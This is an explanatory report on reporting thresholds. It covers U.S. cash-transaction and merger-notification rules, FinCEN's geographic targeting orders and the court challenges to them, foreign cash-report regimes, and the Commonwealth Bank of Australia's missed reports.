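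FinCEN originally argued that criminals were increasingly moving money in small amounts. It said it was withdrawing the plan because more than five years had passed, the cryptocurrency industry had changed, and more public comment would be useful. Coin Center, a group that opposes financial surveillance of cryptocurrency users, welcomed the decision, according to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026).

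The 2020 plan shows that indexing a threshold to prices does not settle every question about where to set it. If criminals do switch to smaller transfers, there is a case for lowering the threshold even while prices rise. But a $250 threshold would have covered many ordinary payments to relatives abroad, and FinCEN would have needed good evidence that the extra records were worth collecting. If the threshold stays at $3,000, inflation also lowers it gradually in real terms, without anyone having to justify the reduction.

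On November 17 FinCEN proposed changes to the rules on identifying the people who own a bank's business customers. The changes do not extend to other BSA requirements, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), so they would not affect the CTR threshold. It seems that by the end of November the Treasury had not proposed a new threshold and Congress had not passed the STREAMLINE Act. The Treasury could raise the threshold without the bill, because it set the $10,000 figure by regulation.

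## Indexing a threshold every year: merger notification in the United States

The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 cash threshold, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adjusts the reporting threshold for company mergers every year. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (the HSR Act), companies planning a large merger or acquisition must notify the government and wait before completing it. Since 2005 the FTC has based the adjustments on changes in gross national product (GNP), the total value of what a country's residents and companies produce in a year. The 2026 threshold is $133.9 million.

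### Notifying and waiting

Before the Act, rival firms often merged quietly, hoping their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time the government found out. Congress wanted to end these "midnight mergers", according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*.

Under the U.S. Code, the buyer and the seller must both notify the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, then wait 30 days. Either agency can ask for more documents, which can extend the wait until 30 days after the companies supply them. If an agency thinks the merger would harm competition, it can ask a court to block it. The agencies can also challenge a merger later, whether or not the companies had to notify them.

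Notifying a merger takes far more work than filing a CTR. The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2005) gives a staff estimate of 39 hours per filing, and most deals need two filings. The buyer also pays a fee, which in 2026 ranges from $35,000 for the smallest notifiable deals to $2.46 million for the largest. Even companies with a harmless merger therefore have reason to stay below the threshold.

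### From $15 million to $133.9 million

The 1976 Act covered a purchase if it left the buyer with more than $15 million of the other company's shares and assets, or with at least 15 percent of them. One company also had to have at least $100 million in sales or assets, and the other at least $10 million. Congress left these amounts unchanged for 24 years. Consumer prices roughly tripled in that time and GNP grew more than fivefold, so the Act covered ever smaller deals in real terms, much as the BSA covered ever smaller deposits.

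In December 2000 Congress raised the $15 million threshold to $50 million and dropped the 15 percent test. Adjusting $15 million for consumer prices would have given about $45 million, and adjusting it for GNP about $82 million. Congress also told the FTC to index the new threshold to GNP.

| Threshold took effect | Size of deal | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | $15 million, or 15 percent of the company | Congress |
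| February 2001 | $50 million | Congress |
| March 2005 | $53.1 million | Index |
| 2025 | $126.4 million | Index |
| February 2026 | $133.9 million | Index |

The 2005 figure comes from the first yearly notice, FTC (2005), and the 2025 figure comes from Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026).

The merger rules contain dozens of examples with dollar amounts, and the FTC did not want to rewrite them every year. In 2005 it added "(as adjusted)" after each amount and began publishing a table of current values each January. It also indexed some amounts that Congress had not told it to index, including a fixed $1 billion limit that the rising $500 million threshold would eventually have approached.

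A buyer may notify the agencies under one year's thresholds and buy the shares under the next year's. The FTC therefore gave buyers one year to reach the threshold they had notified for, even if that threshold changed in the meantime.

The FTC's staff also estimated how much work indexing would save. Companies reported 1,104 deals in fiscal year 2003, and 45 of them would not have needed reporting if the thresholds had risen by one average year's growth in GNP. That would have saved 3,510 hours, or about $1.5 million. Those 45 deals were only 4 percent of the total, but if a fixed threshold added that share every year, filings would rise by about half in ten years.

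### Calculating the 2026 threshold

The law requires the FTC to compare GNP for the latest fiscal year, which ends on September 30, with GNP for the year that ended on September 30, 2003. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) gives the results but not the calculation, which can be reproduced from published statistics.

GNP was at an annual rate of $31,116.469 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Gross National Product (GNP)*, a series on the data website of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. In the third quarter of 2003 it was $11,621.172 billion, according to FRED's *Gross National Product (GNP); Total, Transactions*. The first figure is 2.67757 times the second, and multiplying each original threshold by that ratio gives the 2026 amounts.

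| Original threshold | Multiplied by 2.67757 | Published for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $26.78 million | $26.8 million |
| $50 million | $133.88 million | $133.9 million |
| $100 million | $267.76 million | $267.8 million |
| $200 million | $535.51 million | $535.5 million |

The FTC therefore seems to compare the two third quarters. Averaging the four quarters of each fiscal year would arguably fit the law's wording better, but it gives $134.0 million instead of $133.9 million. The FTC also seems to have changed how it rounds. Its 2005 rule rounded every amount up to the next $100,000, which would have turned $535.51 million into $535.6 million.

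The threshold can also fall. In 2021 it dropped by about 2.13 percent after the economy shrank during the pandemic (Kimpel, Levy and colleagues, 2021, *FTC Publishes Decreased Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2021*). The revised statistics now on FRED show that the economy shrank by only about 0.4 percent between the third quarters of 2019 and 2020, so the 2021 threshold was probably a little too low. The error did not carry over into later years because the FTC calculates each new threshold from the original $50 million instead of the previous year's threshold.

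### Buying a company in stages

Indexing keeps the threshold from eroding, but companies can still try to stay below it. Splitting an acquisition into several small share purchases does not work well, because the law counts everything the buyer would hold after each purchase.

Suppose a manufacturer buys $90 million of a competitor's shares in March 2026 and wants another $50 million in September. Each purchase is below the $133.9 million threshold. But if the first block has kept its value, the second would bring the manufacturer's holding to $140 million, so it must notify the agencies and wait before buying. The merger rule counts all the shares a buyer holds, however long ago it bought them, while a bank adds up cash deposits over a single business day.

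The FTC has set higher thresholds above the first, so a buyer that has notified at one level can keep buying shares until it reaches the next, which is $267.8 million in 2026. Without them, the rule, read literally, would require the manufacturer to notify the agencies again whenever it bought one more share.

### The rule against avoidance devices

Other methods of avoidance depend on how lawyers design the deal. Rule 801.90 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Transactions or devices for avoidance*, 2010) requires the agencies to disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding" the Act and to apply the Act to "the substance of the transaction".

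According to an FTC blog post, the agencies apply the rule by asking whether the companies chose the structure for a benefit that came from avoiding or delaying notification. A structure chosen for an unrelated tax benefit is not an avoidance device, even if it happens to delay the filing. If the structure is an avoidance device, the agencies ignore it and ask whether the underlying deal was large enough to require notification.

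Because of that second step, the rule is milder than the ban on structuring cash. A company that deliberately buys just under the threshold to avoid review hasn't broken the rule, because its purchase really is below the threshold. Splitting cash transactions to avoid a report is a felony, while violating the HSR Act normally leads only to a civil penalty for each day of the violation, up to $42,530 a day in 2019 (Department of Justice, 2019).

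In 2003, FTC staff advised that special dividends could never count as avoidance devices. A special dividend is a one-off payment to shareholders, and paying one shortly before a sale makes the company worth less to the buyer. The staff later withdrew that advice, according to an FTC post.

### Canon, Toshiba and a $900 shell company

In July 2015 Toshiba admitted that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. It decided to sell its medical equipment subsidiary to repair its finances, and it needed to record the proceeds before its fiscal year ended on March 31, 2016. When it was negotiating with Canon in late February, the companies no longer had enough time to notify the antitrust authorities and wait for their review. The government's complaint, printed in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation* (2019), describes what they did instead.

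The companies had their law firms set up a shell company, MS Holding. Toshiba then divided ownership of the subsidiary into 20 voting shares, one non-voting share and 100 options to acquire ordinary shares later. MS Holding paid about $900 for the voting shares, and Canon paid about $6.1 billion for the non-voting share and the options. On paper, neither purchase required notification.

Canon obtained antitrust clearance later that year and used its options in December. The subsidiary then bought out MS Holding at a fixed price. Canon could not have recovered its $6.1 billion even if the authorities had blocked it from using the options.

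The government determined who had really bought the subsidiary by asking who would gain or lose as its value changed. MS Holding had almost nothing at stake, so the government concluded that Canon had become the owner in March, before notifying anyone. Toshiba may have had a good reason to hurry, but the FTC considered it irrelevant because the benefit Toshiba wanted came directly from delaying the notification.

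The government sought at least $6.36 million from each company and settled for $2.5 million each. The combined penalty was less than 0.1 percent of the $6.1 billion price. Toshiba might well have accepted that cost in advance to get the money before its deadline, so the penalty seems too small to deter a similar scheme.

The rule is harder to apply when a company gets another company's technology and employees without an ordinary acquisition. Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a maker of AI chips, and agreed to hire its key employees. Because of this structure, the companies apparently did not notify the agencies, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026). The license was nonexclusive, so Groq could in principle license the same technology to others.

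If Nvidia really bought only a license and hired some people, the rule would not require the companies to report the deal, even if they chose that structure solely to avoid review. The agencies would have a stronger case if the deal left Groq with no real business of its own. Changing the dollar threshold would not affect this question.

### What happened to mergers that became exempt

Congress created a natural experiment when it raised the threshold to $50 million in 2001. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) studied the deals that required notification before the change but not after it. He used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. This helps separate the effect of the exemption from general trends, such as a stock market fall that discourages all mergers.

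The agencies could still challenge the newly exempt deals, but without notifications, their investigations of these deals fell almost to zero. Exempt mergers between competitors rose sharply, and Wollmann attributed effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that the study did not show how the extra mergers affected competition. The objection is fair, because competitors can merge without harming customers, for example if many other firms remain in the market.

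According to research in Microeconomic Insights, dialysis mergers exempt from notification almost completely escaped enforcement, and they concentrated local markets and reduced the quality of care. The researchers estimated that requiring notification of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million.

Even if the benefits were a tenth of that estimate, they would far exceed the cost. But dialysis is an unusually strong case. Patients need frequent treatment and cannot travel far for it, so a cheap acquisition can remove their only alternative. The result is a good argument for requiring dialysis providers to report small mergers, but weaker evidence about small mergers in general.

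### Deals just below the threshold

*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the merger notification threshold. These deals tended to have contract terms that gave the companies more room to negotiate and assign a lower value.

According to a Stanford summary of the study, these terms include payments that depend on future events, extra pay for the acquired company's managers, and longer insurance coverage for its directors. Bunched deals were also more likely to involve privately owned companies.

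Suppose a buyer and an owner agree that a company is worth $140 million. The buyer could pay $125 million at closing and promise up to $15 million more if sales reach a target. The value of that promise is a matter of judgment, and a low estimate would keep the deal below $133.9 million. The buyer could also offer the owner a lower price and a generous salary for staying on as manager.

Indexing makes bunching just below the merger threshold easier to interpret than bunching in cash deposits, because a preference for round numbers is less likely to explain it. Since 2005 the threshold has changed nearly every year, usually to an amount that isn't round, such as $126.4 million. People might like to sell a company for exactly $50 million, but that preference gives them no reason to choose a price just below $126.4 million.

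The study is therefore good evidence that some companies adjust their deals to the threshold. Which companies do so, and why, is less clear. As with cash deposits, most of the deals just below the threshold would have been there anyway. Some of the others may involve companies that only wanted to avoid the fee, the lawyers' time and a month's delay. A seller who really accepts $5 million less to skip the wait has not disguised anything, and under the FTC's reading of rule 801.90 the deal is lawful.

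Kepler and colleagues also found that after these deals, share values, profit margins and product prices rose at both the buyers and their competitors. This makes the innocent explanation less likely for these deals as a group. Competitors usually suffer when a merger only makes the buyer more efficient, but they gain when it weakens competition and everyone can charge more.

However, harmful effects do not prove that companies manipulated the size of their deals. In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa studied mergers below the threshold whose targets were publicly traded. These targets have a market price, so the buyer has little room to assign them an artificially low value. The mergers were still followed by less research spending, fewer patents and less competition than mergers that required notification.

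Deals below the threshold may differ from larger ones in other ways, so this comparison cannot prove that the exemption caused the harm. But it suggests that stricter enforcement against manipulation would not solve the whole problem, because many harmful mergers may be small enough to escape notification without any manipulation.

### What GNP does not measure

GNP tracks the size of the economy, but the danger of a particular merger depends mostly on how many competitors remain in the market. Suppose the only two hospital laundry companies in a region want to merge in a deal worth $100 million. If the companies were large enough, they would have had to notify the agencies in 2005 but not in 2026. The merger would leave hospitals with just as little choice in either year, and the only relevant change is that the national economy has grown.

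GNP also rises faster than prices because it includes growth in population and productivity. Consumer prices rose by roughly 75 percent between 2003 and 2025, so a threshold indexed to prices would have risen from $50 million to about $88 million. The actual threshold, $133.9 million, is about 50 percent higher in real terms than it was in 2003. Congress may have wanted this, since a deal of the same real value matters less in a larger economy. But the FTC sees fewer deals of a given real value each year, even though nobody has shown that these deals have become safer.

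The choice of index would matter even more for cash. Indexing the $10,000 threshold to GNP since 1972 would have raised it to about $217,000 by 2023, roughly three times the level that indexing to prices would have produced. A decision to index the CTR would therefore leave the size of the threshold largely open until the Treasury chose an index.

The Act's company-size tests can also miss acquisitions of technology companies, because they rely on sales and assets, which are poor indicators of a young company's future importance. In 2026 the tests apply to deals of up to $535.5 million. A software company with less than $26.8 million in assets, including cash, and less than $267.8 million in sales falls outside them, so a large competitor could buy it for $500 million without notifying anyone. Indexing keeps the tests current but does not make them better at identifying a future competitor.

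The FTC issued special orders directing large technology companies to disclose acquisitions they had not been required to report, according to ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023). The New York State Senate passed a bill that would have created a state notification rule aimed at the same companies.

Special orders are a sensible addition to an indexed threshold because merger notifications contain no information about the deals below it. The FTC could sample unreported deals in other industries every few years to check whether they are still harmless enough to exempt. Where they are not, as in dialysis, Congress could lower the threshold for that industry alone.

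## Lowering the threshold in one place for a limited time

The Treasury can also collect reports on cash transactions below $10,000 by issuing a geographic targeting order (GTO), which lowers the threshold in a named area for up to 180 days. Since April 2025 FinCEN has used GTOs to make check cashers and other MSBs near the Mexican border report much smaller transactions, at first anything above $200. Courts in California and Texas have blocked FinCEN from enforcing the orders against many of these businesses.

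### What the law allows

Congress gave the Treasury this power in 1988 because launderers were keeping their transactions below $10,000. The U.S. Code's *Records of certain domestic transactions* requires the Treasury to first find "reasonable grounds" for concluding that extra reports are necessary to carry out the BSA's purposes or to prevent evasion. The Treasury can then order a business, or a group of businesses in a geographic area, to report transactions above whatever amount it chooses. An order expires after 180 days, but the Treasury can renew it any number of times if it makes the same finding each time.

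The power used to be narrower. Until 2001 an order could last only 60 days and applied only to financial institutions. Until 2017 it covered only cash and similar instruments, and the Treasury had to find that the reports would both serve the purposes of the BSA and prevent evasion. Now either finding is enough, and an order can cover any transfer of funds.

The Treasury originally expected to use these orders sparingly and in secret. The majority and dissenting opinions in a 2026 appeals court case, *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (Koh and Lee, 2026), describe this history. In 1989 the Treasury said it would choose an area, from a few city blocks to a whole metropolitan area, and send the order by registered or certified mail to the institutions it had identified there. It would not publish the order, because once criminals knew about it they "merely will move on to another non-targeted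 branch". In 1991, for example, it sent an order to a single money remitter after an informant found evidence of wrongdoing there.

In 1996 the Treasury used the power more broadly, ordering money transmitters in the New York area to report cash transfers to Colombia of $750 or more. Officials said that transfers to Colombia fell and that customs officers seized more cash on its way out of the country. They concluded that drug dealers had stopped wiring their money and started smuggling it. That could help the government, since a suitcase of cash is easier to seize than a hundred small transfers. But the fall in transfers doesn't show how much of the missing money came from drugs. Someone who usually sent $800 to his parents might also have avoided the report by sending $700 or by giving the cash to a friend who was flying home.

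### The southwest border orders

In March 2025 FinCEN ordered all money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200. It said the reports would help it act against drug cartels. More than a million people lived in the area, and some of the ZIP codes were surrounded by others that the order did not cover. FinCEN has since replaced the order three times.

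| In effect | Transactions covered | Area |
|---|---|---|
| April 14 to September 9, 2025 | Above $200 | 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas |
| September 10, 2025 to March 6, 2026 | $1,000 or more | Adds two Arizona counties and more of Texas |
| March 7 to September 2, 2026 | $1,000 or more | Adds two more Arizona counties and three in New Mexico |
| September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027 | $1,000 or more | Texas and New Mexico only |

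The two counties added in September 2025 were Santa Cruz and Yuma, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deadline Quickly Approaching for Newly Covered MSBs To Comply* (2025). The March 2026 order added Maricopa and Pima in Arizona and Bernalillo, Doña Ana and San Juan in New Mexico, according to Mondaq. Not all of these are near Mexico; San Juan County, for example, is on the Colorado border.

FinCEN (2025) said the September 2025 order would target illicit transactions "while mitigating burden on legitimate businesses". How much the higher threshold helps a customer depends on the size of each transaction. A worker who cashes an $850 paycheck every week would generate 52 reports a year under a $200 threshold and none under a $1,000 threshold. If her employer paid her $1,700 every two weeks instead, she would generate 26 reports a year under either threshold.

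The current rules are in FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026). An MSB must check the customer's identity before completing the transaction and file an ordinary CTR within 30 days, instead of the usual 15. FinCEN's filing system may display a warning that the amount is below $10,000, which FinCEN instructs businesses to ignore.

The ban on structuring also applies to reports required by a geographic targeting order. A customer who sends $750 on Monday and $750 on Tuesday to avoid the $1,000 threshold is committing a felony. But she could probably go to a shop in a ZIP code the order doesn't cover and lawfully send the whole $1,500 without a report.

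### What the $200 threshold cost one shop

Novedades y Servicios is a small shop in San Diego that cashes checks, sends money and sells money orders. It had never filed a CTR, because it had never had a cash transaction above $10,000. It handled between 2,200 and 2,500 transactions a month, and its owner, Esperanza Gomez Escobar, estimated that the order covered at least 99 percent of them.

She expected each report to take about 25 minutes. At that rate, the shop would have needed 30 to 34 hours of extra work a day, though it usually had one person on duty. The trial court also arrived at more than 30 hours, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Novedades Y Servicios, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*. The shop's complaint gave a lower figure of about 15 to 17 hours, but that was based only on the checks the shop cashed.

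The 25-minute figure seems reasonable. In 2020 FinCEN estimated 22 to 24 minutes for non-bank businesses without automated systems, and the form itself gives an average of 40 minutes. FinCEN's general estimate of eight minutes probably reflects large banks' automated systems.

Software could reduce the work considerably, but the shop's lawyers said that even at four minutes per report, the order would add almost five hours of paperwork a day. A manager in El Paso said such software could cost up to $3,700 a month. At that price, the San Diego shop would spend about $1.60 per report. If the shop charges 2 percent to cash a check, it earns $5 on a $250 check, so the software would take about a third of the fee, not counting labor.

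The order also drove customers away. Escobar said that when she explained the requirement to customers, 50 to 60 percent of them left without completing a transaction. Some were afraid that the government would put them on a list of criminals. Others planned to use a shop outside the area, and a comparable one was five minutes away by car. One customer told her that a shop in an unaffected ZIP code had called to invite him over.

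In his dissent, Judge Kenneth Lee pointed out that these percentages cover only people who heard the explanation, and that some of them may have come back later. He was right that the percentages do not show the shop lost half its revenue. The order was in force in San Diego for only about a week, and the figures come from business owners who wanted the courts to block it. But a second San Diego business reported the same range, and businesses in Texas described similar losses, so the order probably sent many customers elsewhere.

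### The lawsuits

A San Diego judge suspended the $200 order on April 22, 2025, eight days after it took effect. In May the federal trial court for the Southern District of California (2025) issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement against all covered MSBs in the district until the lawsuit ends. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction two to one in July 2026.

The main question in the case was whether the border order was legally an order or a rule. The 1988 law lets the Treasury act by "order". In US administrative law, an order decides a matter concerning particular parties, while a rule sets policy for a whole class of people. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. Judge Lucy Koh, writing for the majority, concluded that the border order was probably a rule because it applied to every MSB in the area, relied on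 general facts about cartels and made policy, so FinCEN should have asked for comments first.

The government replied that FinCEN had chosen the ZIP codes individually, by their distance from the border and their past CTR filings per person. Koh answered that the findings had to concern the businesses, not the places. That reading matches how the Treasury planned to use the power in 1989, but it is harder to reconcile with the statute, because Congress allowed orders to a "group" of institutions in an area and the Treasury can rarely have evidence against each member of a group. FinCEN could name the registered MSBs in its orders, but under Koh's reasoning that would probably not be enough without facts about those businesses.

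Koh also held that FinCEN had probably acted arbitrarily by failing to consider the cost to businesses. The government's only evidence that FinCEN had considered this cost was a draft memo dated "March XX". The government's lawyer told the trial judge that he did not know what the XX meant, and nothing indicated that senior officials had approved the memo.

Lee objected that the shop had given no figures for its revenue or for the cost of an extra employee, so the court could not tell whether the order would put it out of business. He did not defend the order's legality, and wrote that the shop might well win in the end.

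In Texas, a trade association of MSBs won an injunction on May 19, 2025 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi*). Judge Fred Biery called the $200 threshold likely arbitrary, criticized the choice of ZIP codes and found that FinCEN had not considered how cartels would respond (*Texas Association of Money Services Businesses*, 2025). At the Fifth Circuit's hearing in November 2025, Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod said, "There are zip codes five minutes away that are not picked" (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses*, 2025).

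A judge in El Paso issued a second Texas injunction, and the appeal in that case is on hold until the Fifth Circuit decides the appeal of the first (Tan and Ligon, *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*, 2025). The Fifth Circuit had apparently not ruled by September 1, 2026, when Papers, Please!'s *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026) described the government's Texas appeal as still pending.

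These injunctions formally concern the March 2025 order, but FinCEN has exempted the businesses they protect from each later order. Other businesses would have to bring their own lawsuits, as McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026) explains.

FinCEN gave no reason for dropping California and Arizona in September 2026, but the Ninth Circuit's decision may explain it. Dropping California made little difference, because all the covered ZIP codes there were in the two counties where the injunction already applied. Arizona businesses had no injunction, but the decision binds federal trial courts there, so they would have had a strong case if they had sued. Texas and New Mexico are outside the Ninth Circuit.

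### Minnesota and real estate

In 2026 FinCEN used a GTO to investigate suspected fraud against child nutrition programs in Minnesota. From February 12 to August 10, banks and money transmitters in Hennepin and Ramsey counties had to report certain international transfers of $3,000 or more, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Order on Suspected Minnesota Fraud Takes Effect* (2026). They already had to keep records of these transfers, so the order only required them to send that information to FinCEN. Customers did not have to answer new questions, which probably made this order cheaper than the border orders and less likely to drive people away.

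FinCEN has also used GTOs for real estate. From 2016 it required title insurance companies in certain cities to report homes that companies bought without a mortgage, and it renewed and extended these orders for years. In 2024 it adopted a permanent nationwide rule under a different power, its authority to require reports of suspicious transactions. The rule would have covered 800,000 to 850,000 transactions a year at a cost of more than half a billion dollars, according to Reason's *The Federal Government Tried To Spy on Your Financial Transactions* (2026), an opinion piece that opposes the rule. That is roughly $600 per report, far more than the highest estimates for a CTR.

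In March 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule. He held that FinCEN could not treat all such purchases as suspicious just because some criminals make them. FinCEN had argued that 42 percent of covered transactions involved people whom institutions had already reported as suspicious, but the figure came from a limited sample that did not represent the country. Any data FinCEN collects through GTOs will be unrepresentative in the same way if FinCEN chooses the areas for their high risk.

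### Using a temporary order as a test

A temporary threshold could still provide evidence that surveys cannot. GAO's survey recorded only what law enforcement agencies expected from a lower threshold, whereas a GTO produces reports they can use or ignore. FinCEN requires MSBs to enter a code on each report they file under the border order, so it can separate these reports from ordinary CTRs. It could then use its portal log to calculate what share of the $1,000 to $10,000 reports investigators open and compare it with the share for larger transactions at the same businesses.

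FinCEN does not seem to have published that comparison or the number of reports filed under the border orders. Its notice for the September 2026 order does not mention any results from the previous three. Because of the 180-day limit, FinCEN must repeat its finding twice a year, but it does not have to show that the reports were useful. If the current order runs its full term, the border orders will have lasted almost two years.

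The reports also cannot show where the missing customers went, because shops outside the area do not file them. If transactions at a covered shop fall by 40 percent, some customers may have driven to the next ZIP code while others sent smaller amounts or handed their cash to a courier. FinCEN could learn more by asking a sample of shops just outside the area for monthly totals, without names, from before and after an order. Covering a whole county instead of scattered ZIP codes would also make the order harder to avoid by driving to a nearby shop.

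Congress could require FinCEN, before renewing an order, to publish the number of reports filed, their estimated cost and how often investigators opened them. These figures would not reveal anything about individual cases. If investigators rarely opened the reports, FinCEN would have little reason to continue the order, and shops like Novedades could stop filing after six months.

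## Reporting thresholds and cash limits in other countries

Governments deal with large amounts of cash in three main ways. They can require a report on every cash transaction above a set amount, as the United States does, or require one only when a bank suspects a crime. They can also prohibit large cash payments.

Suppose a builder wants to buy a €14,000 van from a dealer with cash he has saved. If the law requires reports of large cash payments, he can buy the van and the dealer files a report. If the law requires reports only of suspicious payments, he can buy it and the dealer probably files nothing. If the law limits cash payments to €10,000, the dealer has to refuse the cash, and the builder must deposit it in a bank and pay by transfer.

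| Country | Type | Amount | Year set | Indexed? | Rule on splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Report | More than US$10,000 | 1972 | No | Banks add up one business day |
| Australia | Report | A$10,000 or more | 1988 | No | Banks report splitting as suspicious |
| Canada | Report | C$10,000 or more | 2002 | No | Banks add up 24 hours |
| European Union | Limit, plus reports by banks | Above €10,000 | 2024, for July 2027 | No, but a review is due by 2030 | Linked payments count as one |
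| Italy | Limit | €1,000, later €5,000 | 2011, 2023 | No, changed by law | Artificially split payments count as one |

The first four rows all use the figure 10,000, in four currencies of different value. In August 2017, A$10,000 was worth US$7,929, according to Fox Business' *Commonwealth Bank Blames Coding Error for Alleged Breaches of Money-Laundering Law*. It seems unlikely that each government arrived at 10,000 by calculating the right amount for its own economy.

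### Cash reports in Australia and Canada

Australia's threshold has stayed at A$10,000 since a 1988 law, although prices there have more than doubled. Banks have 10 business days to send each report to AUSTRAC, the government's financial intelligence agency. The Government of Canada's *Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) and Terrorist Financing Regulations* (2002) set Canada's threshold at C$10,000, which now buys roughly what C$6,000 did then. Canadian banks must also report international transfers of C$10,000 or more, which the CTR does not cover.

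Unlike the United States, both countries require a report for a deposit of exactly 10,000. Round-number deposits therefore do not add to the group just below the threshold, which makes deliberate avoidance slightly easier to measure.

Canadian institutions must add up cash they receive within 24 consecutive hours, but this rule can miss the same deposits as the US same-day rule. In its guidance, the Canadian financial intelligence agency, FINTRAC (2023), tells each business to choose a fixed 24-hour window and treat each window separately. Suppose a customer deposits C$6,000 at 4 p.m. on Monday and another C$6,000 at 10 a.m. on Tuesday. The bank has to file a report if its window starts at noon, but not if it starts at midnight, when the result is the same as for a US bank.

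Canada used to describe the 24 hours as a rolling period, under which any bank would have added the two deposits together. A fixed window is simpler because each deposit belongs to only one window, but it loses most of the rolling period's advantage over the US rule. The only remaining advantage is that customers may not know when their bank's window starts.

Canadian banks calculate three totals: cash brought by one person, cash brought on behalf of one person, and cash for one beneficiary. In one of FINTRAC's examples, Ted deposits $8,000 into his own account and $6,000 into Sally's, and Sally deposits $5,000 into Ted's. The bank files one report for the $14,000 that Ted brought in and another for the $13,000 that went into his account. Both reports include the $8,000 deposit, so together they add up to $27,000, although the three deposits total $19,000.

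The three totals can also fail to combine related deposits. If Martha deposits $9,000 into Mike's account, and Iris deposits $4,000 into Tom's account on Martha's behalf, the bank does not add the deposits together, because Martha made one herself and Iris made the other for her.

In June 2021 Canada began requiring banks to put all the transactions in a 24-hour window on the same report, including any of $10,000 or more, which had previously needed separate reports. Banks could not do this for cash transactions until October 2023, when FINTRAC released the new form.

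### The missing reports at Commonwealth Bank

A small software change at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia stopped tens of thousands of reports. The bank and AUSTRAC later agreed on a statement of what had happened, which is attached to the bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018).

In May 2012 the bank introduced cash machines that counted deposits and credited them immediately. Each type of deposit had a transaction code. The bank's reporting software searched for the two codes used for cash and generated a report whenever the cash came to A$10,000 or more. The bank tested this at launch, and it worked.

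The next month the bank noticed that customers who deposited only cash were seeing an error message in online banking. It fixed the message that November by giving some cash deposits a third code, 5000. Nobody added the new code to the reporting software, so deposits with that code did not generate reports from November 5, 2012 to September 1, 2015. The bank failed to report 53,506 of them, worth A$624.7 million, on time.

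The missing reports made up about 95 percent of those due from the machines, but equaled only 2.3 percent of all the threshold reports the bank filed in that period. There was little sign of a problem in the bank's total of about 2.3 million reports, but a separate count for the machines would have shown that their reports had almost stopped.

AUSTRAC discovered the gap by accident, after the bank filed a report on August 7, 2015, about a suspicious customer and mentioned two large deposits at the machines. AUSTRAC could not find the threshold reports for those two deposits and asked the bank about them. By September 24 the bank had identified and filed all the missing reports. The bank could have found the error years earlier by regularly comparing the number of large deposits in its records with the number of reports it had sent.

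The machines took in less than A$900,000 in May 2012 and about A$1.7 billion in May 2017. According to Fox Business, they accepted up to A$20,000 at a time without requiring depositors to identify themselves. AUSTRAC alleged that the bank did nothing to assess the machines' money laundering risk until mid-2015.

AUSTRAC sued the Commonwealth Bank of Australia in August 2017. Each late report carried a maximum penalty of at least A$11 million, so the theoretical maximum total was more than A$588 billion. The bank argued in *CBA response to amended AUSTRAC and shareholder class action* that the court should treat the late reports as a single course of conduct. In June 2018 the two sides agreed on a penalty of A$700 million for all the bank's violations. The judge approved it and found that none of the violations was deliberate (Federal Court of Australia, 2018).

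According to Banking Day's *CBA pays $700m to shut down money laundering case*, the late reports accounted for A$125 million of the total, or about A$2,300 each. The full penalty equaled about 26 days of the bank's profit, compared with a little more than one day for the Bank of Boston in 1985. The bank had also ignored warnings about the machines, so the penalty seems less severe than it would for an honest mistake alone. It knew by July 2015 that criminals were laundering millions of dollars through the machines, but it did not begin to limit deposits until November 2017. In April 2018 it set a daily limit of A$10,000 for most accounts.

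### Relying on suspicion alone

Some US banks want to abolish CTRs and report only suspicious transactions. For almost three years, AUSTRAC had to rely mainly on suspicious transaction reports to monitor Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines.

The bank sent AUSTRAC 264 suspicion reports on the 130 customers in the case, but on 149 occasions it filed a report late or not at all. Australian law gives a bank three business days to report each new suspicion. On 40 of those occasions, the bank had reported similar activity by the same customer within the previous three months and wrongly thought it did not have to do so again. On 69 others, police had already asked the bank about the customer's account.

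The bank's monitoring was also faulty, so this was not a fair test. When the bank merged data from two systems in October 2012, the account type went missing for 778,370 accounts. Some alert rules depended on whether an account was personal or commercial, so they did not work properly. The bank found this error in June 2014 but did not finish correcting it until October 2015.

Still, the case is a good argument for having both kinds of report, because they failed for different reasons. The threshold reports failed because of a coding error, and many of the suspicion reports failed because employees misunderstood the law. AUSTRAC found the coding error because one suspicion report did arrive.

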